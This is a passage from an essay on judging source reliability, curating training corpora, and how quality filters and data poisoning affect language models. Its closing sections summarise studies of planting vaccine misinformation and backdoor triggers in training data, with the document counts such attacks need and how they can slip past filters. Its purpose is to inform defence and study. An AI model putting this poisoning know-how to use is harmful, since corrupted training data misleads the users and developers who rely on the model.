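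In **round 2**, the weights are about 24, 9 and 4. UC Irvine rises to 0.59, while AT&T falls to 0.23 and BEA to 0.11, which breaks the tie correctly. The recalculated accuracies are 0.88, 0.65 and 0.41.

Further rounds widen the gaps between the sources' estimated accuracies. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava calculate in *Data Fusion* that with accuracies of 0.97, 0.6 and 0.4, the probability that UC Irvine is correct reaches about 0.9. The algorithm had no prior information about Carey or the sources. It found the right answer because Source 1 had agreed with the others more often on other items.

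TruthFinder, an earlier algorithm by Xiaoxin Yin, Jiawei Han and Philip Yu, alternates between sources and claims in the same way. But it calculates the probability of an answer as the chance that at least one source giving it is right, and ignores sources that gave a different answer. Three sources with an accuracy of 0.8 would make an answer 99.2% probable even if a dozen others contradicted it. Yin, Han and Yu knew that these probabilities were too high and added a damping factor to lower them.

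### Copied errors

Sources 4 and 5 copied from Source 3, and Source 5 added its own mistake. If the algorithm treats all five sources as independent and starts again from 0.8, the first round gives Sources 3 and 4 an accuracy of 0.98, Source 5 gets 0.78, and Source 1, the only one with every answer right, gets 0.42. In the second round the algorithm uses these accuracies as weights, and the probability that Carey works at BEA passes 0.9999. The copied errors raise the accuracy scores of the sources that contain them, and the algorithm then treats the errors as almost certain. Simple voting gets the same three researchers wrong, but by three votes to one or two, so the result still shows some doubt. According to Dong and colleagues, TruthFinder also accepts every value from Source 3.

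This also happens in practice. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, by Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, mentions false reports that spread across the web, including a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a "second bankruptcy" of United Airlines.

Dong and colleagues propose turning the textual editor's rule that shared mistakes suggest copying into a probability. A question such as where Carey works has one right answer and many wrong ones, so independent sources often share a true answer but rarely share a false one. With the settings they used on real data (100 possible wrong answers, a 20% error rate, and copiers that copy 80% of their answers), each shared true answer multiplies the odds that one source copied the other by only 1.2, while each shared false answer multiplies them by about 400. Each disagreement divides them by 5.

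Their algorithm estimates copying, accuracy and truth together in every round, and reduces the vote of any source that probably copied. On the table above, it finds Carey's true employer in the fourth round. By the eleventh, it gives Source 1 an accuracy of 0.97 and Sources 3 and 4 an accuracy of 0.40.

Dong and colleagues also tested their method on author lists from 877 online bookshops, covering 1,263 books, and checked 100 of the books against their covers. Voting got 71% of the author lists right. Weighting by accuracy alone got 79%, and adding copy detection raised this to 87%. TruthFinder got 83%, but a version of it without one refinement put the average shop's accuracy at 0.91 when the covers suggested 0.54. The shops that others copied most were not especially accurate, and a vote among ten of them got only 58% of the lists right.

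Accuracy weighting helped on the bookshop data, even without copy detection, but it did worse than plain voting in simulations where four-fifths of the sources were copiers. Whether weighting sources is better than counting them seems to depend on how much copying there is.

The test for copying is circular, because it depends on which values are true, which is what the algorithm is using the test to help find out. For the Harnley bridge, if 16 May is wrong, three web pages that share it almost certainly share an origin, but if it is right, their agreement is hardly evidence of copying. Dong and colleagues reduce the problem by looking for copying from the first round, before a much-copied source can dominate the vote, but they can't remove it.

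### Why some answers have to come from outside

In *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?*, Berti-Equille (2026) tested these methods on sources that were language models. She put multiple-choice questions to 13 agents built on five underlying models, all small by current standards. On one set of 160 general-knowledge questions, the six agents built on one weak model answered 43% to 49% correctly, while the four built on the strongest model answered 76% to 83% correctly. Agents built on the same model tend to make the same mistakes without copying each other.

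Majority voting answered 62.4% of the questions correctly. Dawid–Skene, a standard method for estimating the accuracy of several annotators, scored 50.0% and ranked the weakest agents first. TruthFinder scored 52.5% and the 2009 method with copy detection scored 53.0%, though chance could explain why these two did worse than voting. Dawid–Skene beat voting when Berti-Equille ran it on simulated agents that really were independent, so the methods themselves were sound.

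She then tried counting all the agents on one underlying model as roughly one vote. This requires knowing which model each agent uses, but not which answers are true, and it raised the score to 71.6%. But it helped only because the largest group happened to be weak. When she varied the mix of agents so that the largest group was also the most accurate, the same correction usually made the results worse because it discounted accurate votes. She looked for a statistic that could tell the two situations apart without known correct answers, and found none.

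A table of answers records which sources agree with each other, and the same pattern of agreement can arise whether a group is right or wrong. Li and colleagues' own example, in which three sources give the birthplaces of six politicians, has this problem. Sources 2 and 3 agree on Lincoln, Kennedy and Roosevelt, Source 1 agrees with Source 2 on Washington and with Source 3 on Obama, and all three differ on Gandhi. In the survey, truth discovery chooses Source 2's answer every time, and that answer is always correct, even for Obama, where Source 2 gives Hawaii and the other two give Kenya. But Sources 2 and 3 agree with each other three times, and each agrees with Source 1 once, so the pattern gives no reason to prefer either. Looking up Obama's birthplace would show which of the two to trust, and the method would then get Washington and Gandhi right as well.

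Bovens and Hartmann call such a check calibration. In their example, an archaeologist tests a dating technique on objects with dates chiselled into them before using it on other finds. In the earlier calculation, trust in the source began at 0.5. If the source first gets two known facts right, trust rises to 0.8, and its report then raises the probability of the unlikely claim from 0.1 to 0.5 instead of 0.25. But the known facts have to be well established. If an instrument is instead checked against a second doubtful one, their agreement on implausible readings can lower belief in the claim, because it suggests that both are broken.

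A few checks can help a lot in deciding which source to trust. Berti-Equille picked the agent that did best on 20 labelled questions, and on three of her four tests that agent beat every method of combining answers. It scored 80.5% on the general-knowledge questions.

At Google, Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015) used outside answers on a far larger scale in *Knowledge-Based Trust*. They extracted 2.8 billion simple facts from the web, such as a person's nationality, and estimated the accuracy of 119 million pages. Because their extraction programs often misread pages, they estimated those errors separately so that pages would not lose trust for them. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% of websites by PageRank, Google's measure of how well linked a page is, but all 15 were in the bottom half for accuracy.

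The researchers ran the system twice, once starting every page at an accuracy of 0.8 and once starting pages at their accuracy on facts that also appeared in Freebase, a public database. The Freebase start raised the system's score for ranking true facts above false ones from 0.44 to 0.69, where 1 is perfect. Some of that gain may be circular, because Freebase also supplied most of the test answers. The researchers left out copy detection because nobody had made it work for billions of pages.

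Outside checks also have gaps. The Google team examined 100 highly rated sites by hand and found that 12 had earned much of their score on trivial facts, such as a Hindi film site stating that its films were in Hindi. A dishonest publisher could do this deliberately. In 2009 Dong and colleagues simulated groups of falsifiers trying to plant a false answer among 25 ordinary sources. When the falsifiers were wrong on half of their other answers and simply copied one another, even 1,000 of them could not plant any false answers. When they copied less closely from a leader who was right about everything else, four were enough, and checking the leader's other answers would only have made the false one more believable.

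## Who decides what belongs in a trusted collection?

The better methods for comparing sources start from a few answers that somebody already trusts. The makers of a trusted corpus need many more such judgements, because they must decide whether to include each page. Archivists have argued for about a century over appraisal, the similar task of deciding which records to keep and which to destroy. Some researchers want people who build training corpora to learn from archivists. Archivists have useful habits to teach, but they don't choose records based on whether the contents are true.

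### Jenkinson's case against choosing

Hilary Jenkinson, an English archivist who published an influential manual in 1922, thought archivists should look after records and leave selection to others. *On Impartiality and Interrelatedness* (Hohmann, 2016) reconstructs his reasoning. An office writes letters and keeps accounts to do its business, not to inform historians, and Jenkinson called this quality of its papers impartiality. The papers also depend on one another, since a single decision may leave traces in a letter, a minute and a bill. An archivist who keeps the letter and burns the bill cuts that connection and adds a view the office never intended about what posterity should know. Jenkinson let archivists discard exact copies and almost nothing else.

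Hohmann points out that impartiality is easily misread as meaning that the records or their authors deserve trust. A clerk may lie in a letter to his superiors, but the letter is still part of what the office did that day.

Archivists protect these qualities with two rules about arrangement. They keep one creator's records together and apart from anyone else's (the principle of provenance), and they leave the files in the order the creator gave them (the principle of original order). In Harnley, the bridge register would stay among the town clerk's papers, perhaps next to the printed programme for the opening. A reader who found the two side by side might suspect that the clerk had copied the date from the programme. Readers would lose that clue if an archivist moved the register to a shelf of documents about bridges.

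Modern governments produce far more paper than anyone can store, and Jenkinson thought offices should let less of it pile up. The American archivist F. Gerald Ham objected that letting the creators choose what to keep ignores the problem of volume instead of solving it. The people who run an office would then decide what anyone could later find out about them. Terry Cook, a Canadian archivist, thought that at the extreme this would leave archives reflecting only the official view of history.

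### Schellenberg's tests, and what came after

Theodore Schellenberg of the US National Archives, a critic of Jenkinson, argued that no government can afford to keep all its records, and that scholars couldn't find their way through them if it did (Schellenberg, 1956). Archivists therefore have to choose, and he distinguished two reasons for keeping a record. It has evidential value if it shows how an office was organised and what it did. It has informational value if it contains facts about the people, places or events that the office dealt with. Evidential value depends on what a record is evidence of and how much that matters. Schellenberg explicitly excluded the quality of the evidence from the term's meaning.

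*Evidential Values* (1956), a chapter of the same work, gives a large-scale example of this. During the Second World War, the US Office of Price Administration controlled prices and rationed goods. Its records staff selected papers on each of its four main programmes, from the national office down to the local ones. They kept less than 1% of the total but still covered every part of the work, which they could do because they knew the whole agency. Schellenberg insists that archivists shouldn't appraise papers piecemeal, since a paper's value depends on what else survives.

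For informational value, he sets out three tests in *Informational Values* (1956):

- **Uniqueness.** The archivist asks whether the same facts exist elsewhere in as complete and usable a form, which takes expert knowledge of the subject.
- **Form.** Records that pack many facts into a small space are better, and so are records that people can read without expensive equipment.
- **Importance.** Schellenberg leaves this until last because nobody can say for certain what will matter, or to whom.

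The original US census returns from 1790 to 1880 qualify for inclusion, although the government had published statistical summaries of them. A scholar tracing where a nationality settled may need individuals' names, which the summaries don't include.

Schellenberg ends *The Appraisal of Modern Public Records* (1956) by admitting that nobody can reduce judgements about which records to keep to exact standards. Later archivists moved further away from judging documents one by one. Hans Booms, in Germany, wanted archives to reflect the values of contemporary society and advised archivists to consult scholars. Cook developed what he called macroappraisal, in which archivists first decide which government functions matter most to society, including the government's dealings with citizens, and only then look at the records those functions produced.

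All these archivists disagreed about who should choose and how. None of them proposed checking whether the records were accurate.

### Authentic records and true ones

An archive would keep Harnley's register whether or not the clerk got the date right. The register is authentic if the clerk's office made it in the course of its work and nobody has tampered with it since. If 2 May is wrong, the entry is still evidence of how the office kept its books, and an archivist who corrected it would damage the record. The archive might also hold a resident's letter insisting that the bridge never opened.

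A good archive therefore contains many false statements. Its users expect this and use the archivist's descriptions of who made each record to help judge it. Developers who trust a corpus don't expect the model to make such judgments. A model that treated everything in an archive as true would accept the officials' excuses as readily as the dates they recorded. So the archive seems a better guide for developers who want a model to weigh sources than for those who want to give it only reliable text.

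W. J. Wilson, a historian at the price agency, had suggested that officials could destroy files once somebody had put the important information into a satisfactory narrative. Schellenberg thought this went too far, because the author of an official history has biases, may not be very competent, and writes too soon after the events. He thought an archivist should keep "the evidence on which reinterpretations can be based", so that later readers can disagree with the official version.

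### Training corpora as archives

Jo and Gebru (2020), in *Lessons from Archives*, place ways of collecting data on a scale. At one end is laissez-faire collection, in which developers take whatever the web offers. At the other is the interventionist work of a curated archive such as the Hoover Archives at Stanford, which specialise in the wars and revolutions of the twentieth century. From an interview with Hoover's archivists, Jo and Gebru describe four levels of review:

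1. A committee agrees a mission statement, which fixes the subjects the archive cares about.
2. A committee turns the mission into a policy on what to collect, what to leave out and where to look.
3. Curators appraise each group of papers. They ask whether it fits the mission, how rare it is, whether its provenance is authentic and what value it will have for future generations.
4. Staff go through the folders and documents, index them, and discard items that are irrelevant or too private.

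Archivists also record these decisions, so a later reader can find out why something is missing. Jo and Gebru call such review unheard of in machine learning. Their main example is WebText, the corpus OpenAI built for GPT-2. It contains 8 million documents linked from Reddit posts with at least three net upvotes, so Reddit's users in effect appraised the documents without knowing it.

Jo and Gebru care mostly about fair representation, consent and privacy, not about whether a model learns true facts. They don't assume that an edited source is safe, since newspapers have political slants and cover some topics more than others. They also admit that archives long favoured governments and elites, and began to record ordinary lives in earnest only with the social history of the 1960s.

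The first two levels don't require anyone to read the corpus, so they can work even for billions of pages, which no committee could read. A developer could publish a mission and a collection policy and leave the rest to software. Archivists are moving in that direction too. *Archives and AI* (Colavizza, Blanke and colleagues, 2021) reports that manual appraisal is becoming less feasible as digital records multiply, and describes experiments in which classifiers learned to reproduce experts' decisions about which emails had business value.

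*An Archival Perspective on Pretraining Data* (Desai, Pasquetto and colleagues, 2024) treats existing pretraining corpora as informal archives. Their makers select material, control who can use it and sometimes describe it. The paper compares four well-known corpora.

| Corpus | Makers | How they judged quality | What they did about offensive text |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebText | OpenAI | Used votes on Reddit | Applied a block list |
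| The Pile | Volunteers, later the non-profit EleutherAI | Filtered web pages with a standard tool and left other sources alone | Mostly documented it and left it in |
| ROOTS | BigScience, a group of over 1,000 researchers | Wrote rules against repetition, search-engine spam and stray code | Removed pages with a high share of flagged words |
| Dolma | Allen Institute for AI | Wrote rules, some borrowed from earlier corpora | Used classifiers and rules |

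These decisions are all value judgements, even when they look like technical cleaning, and accuracy isn't among the criteria. They also have lasting effects. Academic researchers made BookCorpus, a collection of self-published novels, for one project. Google then reused it to train an influential model called BERT, and others copied Google. The original researchers have stopped distributing BookCorpus, but copies are still available elsewhere.

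Some archivists have replied that this comparison borrows their procedures but neglects provenance, the principle behind them. In an archive, a record gets its meaning from the activity that produced it and the records around it, but corpus builders take single pages out of that setting. Desai and colleagues concede much of this, noting that most pretraining corpora include little or no information about context or origin. The archivists add that when AI researchers do trace provenance, they tend to look for a single owner who can license the text. A document's history is usually longer than that, and it won't be recorded on a standard form unless somebody is paid to investigate and interpret it.

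This objection is more serious for source weighing than the complaint about too few committees. A corpus could pass all four of Hoover's levels and still reach the model as bare text. The model would benefit from the curators' choices but couldn't weigh the sources itself.

### What quality filters select

Software does most of the appraisal of web text. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) tested what such software selects by rebuilding the quality filter that OpenAI had described for GPT-3, its 2020 model. The filter is a classifier trained to distinguish a random sample of the web from a group made up of books, Wikipedia and pages linked from Reddit. It scores each new page from 0 to 1 by estimating how likely the page is to belong to that group, without checking whether the page's claims are true.

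The researchers applied the filter to 910,000 articles from the websites of American high-school newspapers. School papers were useful because students do much the same job in very different places, and census data describe those places. Across 968 schools, articles scored higher at larger schools and in areas that were less rural, had more adults with degrees and had more expensive homes. Each effect was modest. A doubling of local home values went with a rise of one percentage point in the score, as did a 17-point increase in the share of adults with degrees. All the factors together explained about 14% of the variation between schools.

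The students' choice of topic affected the scores more. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than those about food. Doubling an article's length added 9 points, and using "I", "we" or "you" took away 5, although "I" can indicate the eyewitness testimony that historians look for.

Gururangan and colleagues then compared the scores with human standards of quality. They found no significant difference between the scores of 9,900 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rate as factually reliable and 7,700 from outlets rated as unreliable. Among 12,100 essays from an English-language exam, the filter's scores had little relation to the graders' marks, but essays on whether advertisements exaggerate scored 67 points higher than essays on the comparison topic. The filter also scored Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays below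 fan fiction.

The result for news outlets is important here because it shows that the filter doesn't keep out unreliable news. The filter measures style and subject matter, and unreliable outlets write in the style of news.

Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, extended the work to 10.3 million websites with an "about" page. They extracted each creator's interests, occupation and location from that page, then ran six quality filters and four English-detection filters on another page from the same site. Removing the lowest-scoring tenth of pages by GPT-3's standard eliminated 33% of home inspectors' pages. When they kept only the highest-scoring tenth, 38% of news correspondents' pages remained. The filters also differed in which topics they removed. Google DeepMind's rules for its Gopher model, which check features such as length, repetition and common English words, removed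 blogs less often than almost any other topic, while GPT-3's filter removed them more often than average.

Gopher's rules removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals'. Lucy and colleagues had expected organisations to do better, since they can pay for editors, but the organisations' pages tended to be shorter and more repetitive. A council register put online as a list of one-line entries would probably do badly for the same reasons, while a chatty travel blog would pass. In the Harnley case, the software could easily keep the source that gives 16 May and remove the one that gives 2 May.

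The English detectors had a geographical slant. One was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe. Some of the pages it removed were in English but full of local names, which it mistook for another language, while others really did contain two languages. A country's scores had no significant link to its economic output, so wealth doesn't seem to explain the pattern.

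GPT-3's filter is outdated, but developers still score text for quality, as Ettinger and colleagues did for Olmo 3. The idea of good text has changed. FineWeb-Edu, an open corpus, consists of pages that a classifier rated as educational, and other recent filters select text that resembles helpful answers. Commercial developers seldom say what their classifiers select for.

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) tested 16 automated filters, including recent ones, on web pages in African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar, and in mainstream English. Thirteen were more likely to remove the African American Language pages. The researchers also estimated that African American Language makes up about 0.03% of documents in FineWeb, a large open corpus, and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, the subset selected for educational value, so that selection seems to have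 cut the share about thirtyfold. The absolute figures are rough because they rely on a classifier, and human readers confirmed its identification in fewer than half of the texts they checked.

Keeping more such pages wouldn't automatically help. The readers thought 51% of the texts with features of African American Language probably weren't by native speakers. Some came from companies imitating the language on social media. A model given only the words would learn from the imitation as readily as from the real thing, so here too it would help to know who wrote a page.

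A socially biased filter could leave rural schools underrepresented in a corpus without introducing any factual errors. But if the excluded people know something that others don't, the corpus loses that knowledge. By Schellenberg's test of uniqueness, a home inspector's notes on local houses may be more valuable than another page that resembles Wikipedia.

### Lists of reliable outlets

A developer who wants to select for reliability rather than style can use expert ratings of outlets. In 2023, Hause Lin and colleagues compared six sets of expert ratings of news websites, found that they generally correlated highly, and combined them into a single scale covering 11,520 sites. So at least the order in which the ratings rank outlets doesn't merely reflect the taste of whoever compiled them. The agreement is weaker evidence that the ratings are correct, because the raters may share standards,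 backgrounds or even sources, which would make them less than fully independent.

Experts can't rate the whole web, so a developer might ask language models to do it. Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta as raters. The models' ratings had an average correlation of 0.79 with each other but only 0.50 with those of human experts. All nine also leaned liberal in their ratings of American outlets, and telling a model to answer as a supporter of one party pushed its ratings strongly towards that party. The models are no longer current, but the pattern resembles that of Berti-Equille's agents, which agreed because they had the same weaknesses. A developer who used several models as raters could mistake their agreement for evidence that the ratings were correct.

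Whether a political difference in ratings amounts to bias depends on how accurate the outlets are, and people dispute that too. Gururangan and colleagues cite survey evidence that readers are more likely to regard news as factual when its politics match their own. An expert panel may rate an outlet accurately and still fail to persuade the outlet's readers.

Wikipedia's editors make these judgements in public. They keep a list of sources whose reliability they have repeatedly discussed, and sort them into categories that include generally reliable, no consensus, and not to be used in almost all circumstances. The *Daily Mail*, a British newspaper, has been in that last category since 2017. Each entry summarises the reasons and links to the discussions behind it, and editors can reopen a decision. They can also rate an outlet as reliable on one subject but not on another, which a single score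 for the whole outlet can't show. The list is meant for people writing an encyclopedia, though. It won't include Harnley council, for example, and a source's absence from it isn't evidence about its quality.

A more drastic idea is to correct the text itself. In June 2025, Elon Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI, announced on X that the company would use its Grok model to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding missing information and deleting errors, and then retrain on the result. He also asked X users for "divisive facts" to use in training, by which he meant things that were politically incorrect but true.

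Some of this rewriting could be useful, since a model that compared thousands of documents might catch a misprinted date that no human editor would notice. But unlike a filter, which leaves the surviving pages unchanged, rewriting replaces them with one company's reading. This is close to Wilson's proposal to keep the narrative and destroy the files, and Schellenberg's reply applies to it. If the original text isn't in the training data, the next model can learn which account the previous model kept, but not that two sources disagreed. The previous model also learned from the uncorrected text, so it could reintroduce that text's errors as corrections. Keeping the originals and publishing every change would answer part of the objection, but Musk promised neither in his announcement.

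The same comparison suggests a reason to defend lists. Marshall (2006), in *Accounting for Disposition*, argues that society delegates the selection of records to archivists, who must account for their decisions to keep the public's trust. A published list lets the compilers of a corpus account for theirs. An outlet can find its own entry, read the reason and dispute it. Critics can count how many entries lean left or right. If the compilers were wrong about one newspaper, they can correct that entry without changing the others.

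Trust that a model has learned is much harder to examine. It is spread across the weights, with no entry for the *Daily Mail* that anyone could read or edit. Researchers can only infer it from the model's behaviour, as Ashkinaze and colleagues did for news outlets. Such a test covers only the outlets and questions in it, and someone has to repeat it for every new model. Machine filters fall in between. Outsiders can run one on any page, but Gururangan and colleagues first had to rebuild GPT-3's filter from a description.

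The defence works only if developers publish their lists, and often they don't. OpenAI released the names of WebText's most common websites but never the corpus. Even a public list is easier to correct in some uses than in others. A developer who uses it to choose pages for retrieval can remove an outlet and see the effect in the next answer. If the developer used it to choose pretraining data, the model has already learned from the outlet, and the correction takes effect only when the developer trains a new model.

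## What does filtering training data achieve, and what does it let through?

Quality filters like the one Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt make models better at standard tests. They also let through well-written false text, and a surprisingly small amount of it can affect the claims a model generates.

### How a quality filter works

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, set out the usual procedure:

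1. Developers choose a small set of reference text that they consider good, such as Wikipedia articles or helpful answers to questions.
2. A program turns each document into a list of numbers (384 of them in the researchers' version), so that documents with similar content get similar lists.
3. The developers train a classifier on equal numbers of reference documents and ordinary web documents, until it can tell the two groups apart.
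4. The classifier gives every web document a score from 0 to 1, which estimates how likely the document is to belong to the reference set.
5. The developers keep the documents with the highest scores, perhaps the top 10%, and train the model on those.

The reference set is usually too small to train a model on, so it is used only to guide the selection. People use their judgement to choose the reference text and the share of web pages to keep, but nobody has to read the pages.

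For years it was hard to tell how much filtering helped, because developers who changed their data usually changed other things too. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang et al., 2024) kept the training procedure fixed and varied only the text. Its 416 experiments drew on 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

One series of experiments scored models with 1.4 billion parameters (weights) on 22 tests, where 0 means guessing and 100 means perfect. Models trained on text filtered only by simple rules and deduplication scored 27.5. Filtering further with a basic classifier that looks at words and pairs of words raised the score to 30.2, compared with 28.6 for asking a language model whether each document was helpful. Keeping only the fifth of pages with the highest PageRank lowered the score to 26.1, so links were a poor guide to useful training text, as they were to the accuracy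 of gossip sites.

The reference text mattered more than the filtering method. With larger models, using Wikipedia as the reference gave a score of 35.7, and a mixture like the one OpenAI used for GPT-3 gave 37.5. The best reference set scored 41.0 and combined instructions and answers with popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. Keeping the top 10% of documents also worked better than keeping 15% or 20%.

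A model of 7 billion parameters trained on text selected by the best filter answered 64% of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which guessing gets 25%. The best earlier model with public training data had scored 6.6 points lower and used more computing power. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66% but used 6.6 times as much computing power. Today's models are far better than any of these, but the comparison still shows how much computing power the choice of text can save. Other open projects, including the predecessor of Olmo 3, later built on this work.

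Two of the results cast doubt on assembling a corpus from reputable sources. Human judgements of quality were little help in identifying good training text. When Li and colleagues replaced a third of their filtered web text with Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and similar sources, the score fell from 31.1 to 29.9. The same sources had improved collections that were filtered less strictly, so they were better than average web text but apparently worse than the best of it, at least for these tests.

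Strict filtering also has a drawback that appears only in long training runs. A developer who keeps only 10% of the text may run out and have to train the model on the same pages again. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, cite experiments with models of up to 9 billion parameters in which unfiltered text began to give better results than filtered text once the researchers had to repeat the filtered pages many times.

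### Discarding noise

It would be natural to think that a quality filter finds web pages that resemble the reference text. Nait Saada and colleagues show that this isn't quite what happens. If the classifier is as accurate as it can be, a document's score is

score = *p*(reference) / (*p*(reference) + *p*(web))

where *p*(reference) is how common such a document is in the reference set and *p*(web) is how common it is on the web. Only the ratio of the two matters, as with the likelihood ratios used to weigh testimony. Suppose recipes make up 10% of a reference set and 5% of the web, while explanations of chemistry make up 1% of the reference set and 0.1% of the web. The ratios are 2 and 10, so recipes score 0.67 and chemistry scores 0.91. A strict filter could throw out every recipe, although the reference set contains ten times as many recipes as chemistry explanations.

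The researchers trained small models on text filtered more and more strictly. Scores on a school science test generally rose, but with most reference sets the models eventually got worse at predicting the reference text. With two of the sets, a model trained on strictly filtered text predicted the reference text worse than one trained on the unfiltered web.

They then tested what happens when a developer has as much reference text as they want. They filtered the web once, kept the top 20%, and used the result as a new reference set, large enough to train on directly. A model trained on it scored 50.1%. Another model, trained on the top 1% of web text according to a second filter that used this new reference set, scored 53.8%. Nait Saada and colleagues explain that any reference set contains some weak documents, which tend to look like ordinary web text, and that the filter gives such documents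 low scores wherever they occur. So most of the benefit comes from removing bad text (garbled pages, spam, lists of keywords), and a small "golden" collection is more useful for training a filter than for training a model. Most of these experiments used models with only 350 million parameters, so the exact figures may not hold for large ones. But Matlin and colleagues report a compatible result from experiments on English web text, where choosing pages for their similarity to a reference collection did no better than choosing them at random.

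Nait Saada and colleagues propose a test of whether a filter's score measures quality. If one collection is better than another, a model trained on the better one should predict even the worse collection more accurately than a model trained on that collection, because it has learned more per page. This was mostly true when they deliberately made text worse by shuffling the words in some of the documents, but not when they ranked collections by a filter's scores. They conclude that the score is closer to a measure of style or subject matter, and that developers should regard filtering only as a way to fit a model to the tests they will use.

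A model that correctly answers a question about photosynthesis on those tests has stated something true, so a filter that raises exam scores probably makes a model more accurate about the things exams cover. But exams cover facts that thousands of pages get right, not when Harnley's footbridge opened or whether there is any truth to last week's rumour about a vaccine. A clear, friendly explanation of a false claim is also very close in style to the Reddit posts that made the best reference text. Those posts became popular because readers voted for them, and readers can vote for a wrong explanation if they enjoy it.

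Filtering out whole documents is also imprecise. Matlin and colleagues describe an attempt to make a small model less abusive by finding the documents that contributed most to its abusive language. Removing the top 10% of documents reduced the abuse by at most 10%. Removing half of the documents reduced it by 33% and damaged the model's general ability. Suppressing particular clusters of words during training cut the abuse to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level. Factual errors are probably scattered across documents in much the same way, so that an otherwise careful page may contain one wrong date.

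### How much false text does harm?

A filter that removed 99% of the false text in a corpus would be impressive, but whether it was enough would depend on how much damage the remaining 1% could do.

In a *Nature Medicine* study, Alber and colleagues planted false medical text in a popular training dataset and compared the resulting models with clean ones, as AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025) summarises. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation increased harmful content in the model's output by 4.8%. The million tokens came to 2,000 articles, which a language model could write for five dollars. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the altered models did as well as clean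 ones on standard medical benchmarks, so a developer who relied on those tests would not have noticed the poisoning.

A rise of 4.8% is modest, but it came from a very small dose. If 0.1% of a collection were vaccine misinformation, a filter that caught 99% of it would leave 0.001%, the dose that Alber and colleagues used. A quality filter would probably catch much less than 99%, because it keeps fluent articles. The researchers also tried checking the model's output for harmful claims, which doesn't depend on catching every bad article beforehand.

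The number of poisoned documents in a training corpus may matter more than their percentage. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when a model's input contains a particular phrase. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into the training text to make the models produce gibberish in response to the phrase. A hundred documents had no clear effect. With 250, the backdoor worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

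The same pattern appeared with a different backdoor, which switched the model's output from English to German, and in fine-tuning, where increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. In these experiments, larger collections gave no protection, because the result depended on the number of bad documents and hardly at all on their share of the data.

If a filter removed 90% of poisoned documents at random, an attacker would have to publish 2,500 to get 250 through. At 99%, the attacker would need 25,000. Filtering therefore makes an attack harder but not impossible. In practice, the filter's errors wouldn't be random. A filter that passes one document will usually pass others written in the same way, so its success rate on ordinary web pages is a poor guide to how well it would stop someone trying to get past it. Relying on a famous source doesn't help much either.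 Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker might be able to alter up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia.

These numbers may not apply directly to false beliefs, because Souly and colleagues planted no false facts. Their documents contained long stretches of random text, which a quality filter might well have caught, but they did not test one. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor, and they did not test whether either backdoor would survive the training that turns a model into an assistant. They also point out that the defender can inspect both the data and the finished model after the attacker has committed to a plan.

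The most important difference is probably how much other text contradicts the bad documents. No other text in the collection shows what should follow a backdoor's phrase, so nothing contradicts the 250 documents that do. A great many accurate articles contradict the false ones about vaccines. Harnley's bridge is closer to the first case, since only a single register entry contradicts the three web pages. If this is right, a filter that catches most bad text protects a model fairly well on widely covered subjects but rather badly on obscure ones.

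Planting false beliefs can also be difficult. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted models that couldn't help anyone misuse biology, so they had a language model rewrite scientific papers on risky subjects with errors in them, then mixed the results into the last part of pretraining. The false papers gave no clear benefit over leaving the subject out, and training on them often made the models' answers more accurate. The researchers suspect that the rewritten papers taught the models enough about the subject to guess better, and that errors introduced separately into each paper never added up to a coherent false belief. Krestnikov's results support the second explanation, because his small models could overcome random errors but not a consistent false rule. Many writers making unrelated errors may therefore do less harm than one organisation repeating the same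 false story.

### What happens when the model can search

The main experiment in *Deep Ignorance* is the best evidence of what filtering can do. The researchers removed text about the risky parts of biology, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. A program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a long list. The strictest filter discarded every flagged document, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining. A milder filter sent the flagged documents from the last stage to a classifier, which kept about half of them. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used in training.

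The filtering worked very well. On one kind of test, where the models rated each possible answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general knowledge was not noticeably worse. They still knew little about the missing material after further training on about 300 million tokens of it, whereas earlier methods of suppressing knowledge in a finished model had typically failed within a few hundred steps of such training.

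However, removing a subject is much easier than removing falsehood. Writing about viruses has its own vocabulary, so a list of words finds most of it, and the researchers could accept losing harmless pages as well. False statements about a bridge use the same words as true ones, so a developer could be sure of removing every false date for Harnley's footbridge only by removing every page that mentioned it, including the register.

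The researchers then tested the models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions made from the abstracts of biology papers, both with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract, as did the model trained on everything. Filtering had removed the knowledge from the weights but not the ability to understand a passage and use it.

O'Brien and colleagues saw this as a gap in a safeguard, because a model with a search tool can look up what its developers left out. A developer who wants true answers benefits when the model retrieves a correct fact it never learned, but the model can presumably use an incorrect one just as easily. The experiment supplied only accurate passages, so it didn't test whether a filtered model would believe a false one, but nothing about the filtering would help the model reject it. For example, a model that never saw 16 May in training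 will still see it if a search returns the travel blog.

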